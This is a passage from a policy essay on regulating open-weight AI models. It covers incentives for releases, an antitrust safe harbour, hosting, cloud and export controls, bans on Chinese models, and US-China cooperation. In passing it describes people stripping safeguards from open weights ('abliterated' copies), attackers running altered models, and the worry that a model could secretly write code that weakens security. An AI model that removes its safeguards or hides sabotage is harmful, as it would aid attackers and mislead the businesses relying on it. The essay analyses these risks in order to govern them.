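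Unlike tax breaks and liability protection, grants reach small developers before they have any revenue. But the government pays whether or not the safeguard works, and some of the money will go to research companies would have done anyway. The government could at least require recipients to publish their tampering tests, including the ones their safeguards failed.

### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

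In October 2026 Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a more unusual reward in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. They would give companies protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, if the companies commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. Leading AI companies want this protection.

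The companies want this protection because some safety measures look like cartel behavior. If two competitors agree to delay their next models until they have tested them properly, they are also agreeing to restrict supply. Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation clearly benefits the public. The companies also want to work together against distillation by Chinese competitors.

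In return, the Manhattan Institute expects the public to get a better supply of American open models. American releases are currently voluntary and irregular, so businesses can't plan around them and often start with Qwen or DeepSeek instead. Regular releases would let many hosting companies offer the same American model, and competition between them would push its price towards the cost of the computing.

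There is a precedent for a safe harbour, though not for one offered in exchange for safeguards. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Just Security, 2026) says companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers feared antitrust claims. The US antitrust agencies said in 2014 that legitimate sharing did not raise antitrust problems, and Congress wrote an exemption into law in 2015. The article says the law dramatically improved certainty, though it may not have changed much about what was legal. This is fairly weak evidence that a safe harbour changes behaviour, because the article does not measure how much more companies shared afterwards and was written by people who helped shape a similar bill for AI.

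The U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is also the main practical problem for the Manhattan Institute, because it would give companies the protection without requiring any open releases. Competitors could share information about serious AI risks, or agree to delay a model, if they did so solely to reduce those risks. They would have to prove their good faith if sued, and notify the Justice Department before any joint delay. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop them if their actions were likely to increase the risks overall.

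Companies may also get some of what they want without Congress. CEI, a free-market think tank, has asked the antitrust agencies to add a safe harbour for AI safety work to their guidelines. The Justice Department can also review a planned collaboration and say that it doesn't intend to challenge the plan. ProMarket notes that it did so quickly for medical suppliers during the Covid-19 pandemic. Just Security objects that such reviews often take months, and that agency guidance can't stop private lawsuits. So a statutory exemption is still worth something to the companies, but perhaps not enough to make them publish models they would rather sell.

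Others object to granting the protection at all. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". This suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to delay models together could use safety as an excuse to avoid competing. The bill's notice requirement and burden of proof reduce this danger, but the Justice Department would have to judge technical claims about risk that the companies understand much better than it does.

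The trade could also exclude the companies whose cooperation on safety is most valuable. These are the companies with the most dangerous models, which should be the slowest to publish. If one of them refused to commit to open releases for good safety reasons, it would also lose the legal protection for safety cooperation. The independent evaluation is supposed to prevent a dangerous release, but a fixed schedule would put pressure on the evaluators to finish in time. The trade would be safer if a company could meet its commitment with an older or filtered model, and could delay a release without penalty whenever a model failed the evaluation.

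### Paying for safer open models

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US government pay developers directly through an advance market commitment. The government would promise a set sum to American companies that produce leading open-weight models meeting objective criteria for performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no share in the companies. Hedlin thinks the promise would help open-weight developers attract private investors, who are wary of a product that people can download for free. The commitment would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars.

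Hedlin also proposes that federal agencies prefer secure American open-weight models over closed ones where customising and self-hosting help most. The third proposal is that closed companies sell "distillation rights", which would let American open-weight developers lawfully train on the outputs of the best closed models.

The case for this is that the US has the researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity, so it could develop better safeguards and spread them through its own releases. Hedlin compares this to the US sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. Having leading open models would also make the US more credible in talks with China about common standards, because it would be offering to limit itself as well.

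Paying on delivery is better than giving grants, and it avoids driving companies abroad. But its value depends on the safety criteria. With billions at stake, developers would have a strong incentive to build whatever passed the government's test, and nobody yet knows how to write a test of tamper resistance that would withstand that much effort. The government could pay part of the sum on release and the rest a year or two later, if independent testers still hadn't broken the safeguard within a stated budget.

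The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks. A country with a reactor wants to avoid a meltdown on its own territory, so it has good reason to adopt a free safety improvement. The developer of an open-weight model bears very little of the harm when others misuse it, and may lose customers by adding a filter. Chinese developers might adopt American safeguards that were cheap and didn't harm performance, but sharing the method wouldn't give them a reason to do so.

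Better American models would probably attract many ordinary users, but attackers would still look for the least protected model that is good enough. Distillation rights could increase the risk by restoring knowledge that an open-weight developer had filtered out of its own data. A contract could limit which subjects the outputs cover, and the government could make that limit a condition of payment.

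## Can rules reach weights that are modified or published abroad?

National rules can reach the large hosting sites, cloud companies and businesses that handle most open-weight models, but not someone who already has a copy and runs it at home. So they can make a dangerous model harder for casual users to get, but they do little to stop organised criminals and nothing to stop states. When a developer publishes weights abroad, other governments can usually act only afterwards. Preventing the release depends on the developer's own country, which is currently China for the strongest open models.

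### From developer to user

Kamachee and colleagues traced how open-weight image and video models spread. A developer puts the weights on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Other people download and alter them, then upload the results, sometimes several times over. App makers build products on the altered versions. The researchers call developers and hosting sites "critical bottlenecks". Text models spread in much the same way, and the largest ones usually also need a cloud company's machines.

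| Who has the weights | What a law could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests before publication | Developers abroad who sell nothing in the country |
| Hosting site | Removal of dangerous models and stripped copies | File-sharing networks and foreign sites |
| Cloud company | Customer checks, and safeguards on models it runs itself | Private machines and false identities |
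| Modifier | A record of the original model, and penalties for stripping a dangerous one | Anonymous modifiers |
| Business | A list of the models in its products | Renamed models of unknown origin |
| Private user | Obedience to ordinary criminal law | Anyone the police can't identify |

### Hosting sites

When a hosting site removes a dangerous model that a regulator has reported, the law could require the site to look for copies. The site can find exact copies by the file's digital fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. It could instead compare the weights, since removing a model's refusals usually changes them only slightly. This takes far less computing power than a tampering test. Comparing weights wouldn't work for small add-ons, which contain only the changes, but an add-on's files usually have to identify the model it fits.

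Uploaders want people to download stripped copies, so they also make them easy to find with labels such as "uncensored" and "abliterated". If sites searched for these words, uploaders would probably switch to coded names, which would at least make the copies harder for casual users to find.

Determined users can get model weights from other sources. Kamachee and colleagues found a website that archives models and content from Civitai specifically to evade its moderation. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network. An American removal order wouldn't bind ModelScope, Alibaba's hosting site.

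Hosting sites could do more if they acted before copies spread. They could withhold the few new models above a capability threshold from public view for several days while a government institute ran quick tests. A developer could publish elsewhere in the meantime, but it would lose part of its audience.

Lawfare mentions a broader proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. A cautious site would then delete a harmless Chinese translation model and keep a dangerous American one. It would make more sense to hold a site liable for ignoring a notice that a model had failed a safety test, wherever the model came from.

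### Cloud companies

Cloud companies can do the most when they run a model for their customers, because they can add content filters, keep records and close accounts. These measures give an open-weight model many of the protections of a closed one. Microsoft, for example, offers DeepSeek's R1 through its cloud, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). A law could require these system-level safeguards for any model above the capability floor.

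If customers rent bare machines and load their own files, the cloud company may not know which model they are using. It can still check their identities and respond to reports of attacks. Searching their files for banned weights would be much more intrusive, especially if the customer is a hospital, and wouldn't work if the files were encrypted. In 2024 the US government proposed making cloud companies identify foreign customers and report large training runs, but the rule never took effect. The rule wouldn't have caught people removing a model's refusals, because that takes far less computing power than a large training run.

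How much a cloud company can prevent also depends on the model's size. Stored at four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, which fills the memory of at least ten Nvidia H200 chips. In practice, someone would probably use two eight-chip machines, which cost several hundred thousand dollars to buy. OpenAI's gpt-oss takes up about 60 gigabytes at the same precision and fits on one chip. Customer checks could therefore stop a lone amateur from running Kimi K3 at a useful speed, but would make little difference with gpt-oss. A criminal group could afford to rent 16 chips for Kimi K3, which would cost $48 an hour at an assumed $3 per chip, and would only need a careless provider or a stolen account to get past the checks.

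### Who would a national ban stop?

MacCarthy argues that the US review of new models should include open weights and that models that fail it should be banned. Critics say such a ban would stop only people who obey the law. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says published weights spread worldwide in minutes and "bad actors abroad would simply download them". Amodei makes a similar argument against banning American businesses from using Chinese models.

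MacCarthy replies that attackers need somewhere to get the weights or run them, and that American law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A ban would push dangerous models onto the dark web and make them about as unattractive to ordinary users as other material there. Governments also ban guns and child abuse images, although some people break those laws.

The comparison with guns is weak because a smuggler has to obtain and move every gun, while one copy of a model can supply everyone. MacCarthy also overstates how much people need large hosting sites and cloud providers, since they can use file-sharing networks and their own machines. But the argument still holds for some users.

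A removal order would probably affect casual users most. Someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate may give up if the app disappears and they would have to install a model from an obscure archive instead. But disreputable sites can still attract many people. Kamachee and colleagues cite an analysis by the research company Graphika, which found that 34 providers of fake sexual images drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. Those sites were easy to reach and advertised heavily through spam. A removal order would therefore work better if it also covered apps, search results and payment services.

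Organised criminals have more reason to persist, and they already use the dark-web markets that MacCarthy mentions. The attacker in the Acronis case ran altered open-weight models locally from Taiwan. An American ban wouldn't have applied to that person, though removing the models from American sites might have slowed the attacker down. Customer checks could raise the cost of running the largest models, but probably not by enough to deter a profitable group.

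A ban would have no direct effect on a state, because a state can store the weights, buy or build the machines, and remove the safeguards itself.

MacCarthy's argument is stronger for biological weapons than the argument about criminals suggests. A novice may have no criminal contacts and little money for hardware, so making the model harder to get could stop many of them. But a ban that stopped 95% of novices would still leave a serious danger, because a single success could cause a pandemic. Removal is therefore worth attempting in biology, but it can't replace testing before release.

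The ban would restrict law-abiding companies most, which is its main drawback. Hugging Face's investigators needed an open-weight model after the July break-in, and a ban on that model would have hindered them more than it would have hindered the next attacker. This is a good reason to limit bans to models that fail a test for a specific, serious danger.

### Where export controls can work

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology to foreigners. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

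Khawam opens with an example involving hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The order was crude, but it took effect because Anthropic still held the weights.

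The obvious time to control an American open-weight model is therefore before it is published, but US export rules haven't done so. A January 2025 rule required a worldwide licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but Perkins Coie, a law firm, notes that it didn't control open-weight models. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises this exclusion. A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

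Controlling publication would have its own drawbacks. According to a Just Security article, developers would have to check who was downloading their models, which would end open access and do little about misuse at home. Shutting down American open-weight development would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models, according to another Just Security article. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether free-speech law protects weights, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. These objections apply less to a rule that delays only models that test above a danger threshold.

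Export controls are weaker against weights that a foreign company publishes. The 2025 rule also covered closed weights made abroad on chips that used American technology, as the law firm King & Spalding explains. A future rule could claim the same authority over open weights trained in China, but the US would still have to punish a company outside its reach. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, published GLM-5.3 even though the Commerce Department had already put it on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies.

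Regulators' remaining point of control is the supply of chips. Anthropic argued in its July statement on open weights that chip controls indirectly reduce misuse by making it harder to train powerful models beyond the reach of US law. These controls may slow Chinese developers, but they affect careful and careless developers equally, so they give developers no reason to add safeguards.

### Purchasing bans and the House report

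On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their seven-month investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

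The chairmen compare this to the spread of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen think AI models could be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it in another product without saying where it came from.

The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include:

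- building an American open-weight AI initiative;
- setting a standard for where models come from, with an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models in a product;
- barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure; and
- evaluating Chinese models systematically.

In a smaller step, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies in October to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek, but it doesn't apply to private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that third-party products will be difficult to track. A bill of materials would help, provided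 each supplier knows and honestly reports what it used.

Purchasing bans can protect an agency from a model with hidden flaws or from depending on a foreign supplier, but not from someone else's use of the same model. In the chairmen's own example, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korea had restricted DeepSeek on government computers since February 2025, but that couldn't stop an attacker from using it.

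The chairmen also warn that people can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing. This is a serious concern, but it applies equally to an American model with removable safeguards. The American initiative they want could increase the supply of such models unless the government makes durable safeguards a condition of its support.

### Would Chinese and American models face the same rule?

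A rule based on safeguards can treat Chinese and American models alike, because testers can tamper with any weights they can download. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, supports this approach and proposes mandatory safety testing for every model. Under this rule, a Chinese model trained on well-filtered biology data could pass while an unfiltered American one failed, whereas a ban based on origin could block the Chinese model and allow the American one.

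Equal treatment would be harder in practice, because a Chinese developer can refuse to share its training records or to wait for test results. The regulator shouldn't fail a model for lack of paperwork if the weights pass a thorough test. But it could demand a wider safety margin when it can't check how the developer trained the model, and do the same for an American company that withholds its records.

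Hidden behaviour is a better reason to consider origin. The House report warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. A tampering test for dangerous biology wouldn't show whether a model writes code that secretly weakens a bank's security. A government could reasonably have separate rules for sensitive systems, as long as it didn't present them as protection against misuse by attackers.

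MacCarthy would make passing the tests a condition of access to the American market, for both foreign and domestic models. The EU has a version of this condition in its AI Act, which applies to foreign developers that put models on the EU market and requires those whose models pose systemic risk to appoint a representative there. How much leverage this gives a government depends on what the developer would lose. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash hadn't paid a Chinese developer or kept a contract with one. If Alibaba earns nothing from Airbnb's use of its weights, it would lose little besides influence if Airbnb stopped using them.

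The House report says some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The threat of exclusion from a market may become more persuasive as developers earn more from foreign companies. Until then, a regulator might get better results by placing the duty on the first large company to host or sell the model in its country, much as product laws hold importers responsible for foreign goods.

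### What does one unfiltered release undo?

Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen with the best filtered model and a 3% chance with an unfiltered foreign one. An American company is about to publish a model that would give the novice a 2% chance if unfiltered. Filtering it would protect the public from people who can't find or run the foreign model, but not from those who can, because the foreign model already helps them more. Hosting and cloud rules that keep some people from the foreign model therefore make other developers' filters more valuable, even if others evade the rules.

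If the American model would give the novice a 5% chance unfiltered, filtering prevents a rise from 3% to 5%. The benefit lasts until someone publishes an equally capable model without a filter, so filtering does the most good on the strongest open-weight models. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 84 days ahead of Amazon's Ergo in early December. Moonshot would therefore probably do more good than Amazon by filtering dangerous biology from its next model. That could stop the best available tool from getting better, though it wouldn't remove knowledge from the weights already in circulation.

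How much an unfiltered foreign release weakens the case for filtering depends on the harm. For sexual images, many people will use whichever popular app is easiest, so filtering a popular model can help even if a better unfiltered one exists. For hacking, nobody has shown that filtering works well, so an unfiltered foreign release may not undo much.

### What could the US and China agree on?

The US and Chinese governments have started to discuss AI safety, but they don't seem to have agreed on when developers may publish weights. In July 2026 both joined 19 other Asia-Pacific economies in backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance", according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). That phrase could cover measures as different as encrypted downloads and tamper-resistant weights.

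CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two presidents made the agreement in September. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a new dialogue would share testing methods and create a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

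Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Bessent said afterwards they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Trump opposed global AI regulation at the same gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

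A broad treaty on open weights therefore looks unlikely. China would also have commercial and political reasons to refuse one, since its State Council wants to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House report. The report also says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such restrictions could prevent releases that American law can't reach, although Beijing's reasons might have nothing to do with safety.

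MacCarthy thinks cooperation can last if the shared interest is clear, narrow and technical, and points out that the two countries already work together against online child abuse networks and scam centres. Preventing biological weapons fits that description best. Each government could require its developers to filter dangerous biology from their most capable open-weight models and to pass a common tampering test before publishing them. This would cost developers little and needn't stop China from promoting its models abroad. Cooperating on hacking would be much harder, because both governments hack each other and a shared test could reveal what their own hackers can do.

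The alert line could also carry warnings about copies stripped of safeguards, so that Hugging Face and ModelScope could remove them at about the same time. Each country could check the other's compliance by downloading its published models and repeating the tests, without inspecting any laboratory. But it would find a violation only after the weights were public. Advance notice would therefore be the more valuable promise, especially if the other country's testers also got a few weeks of access before release.
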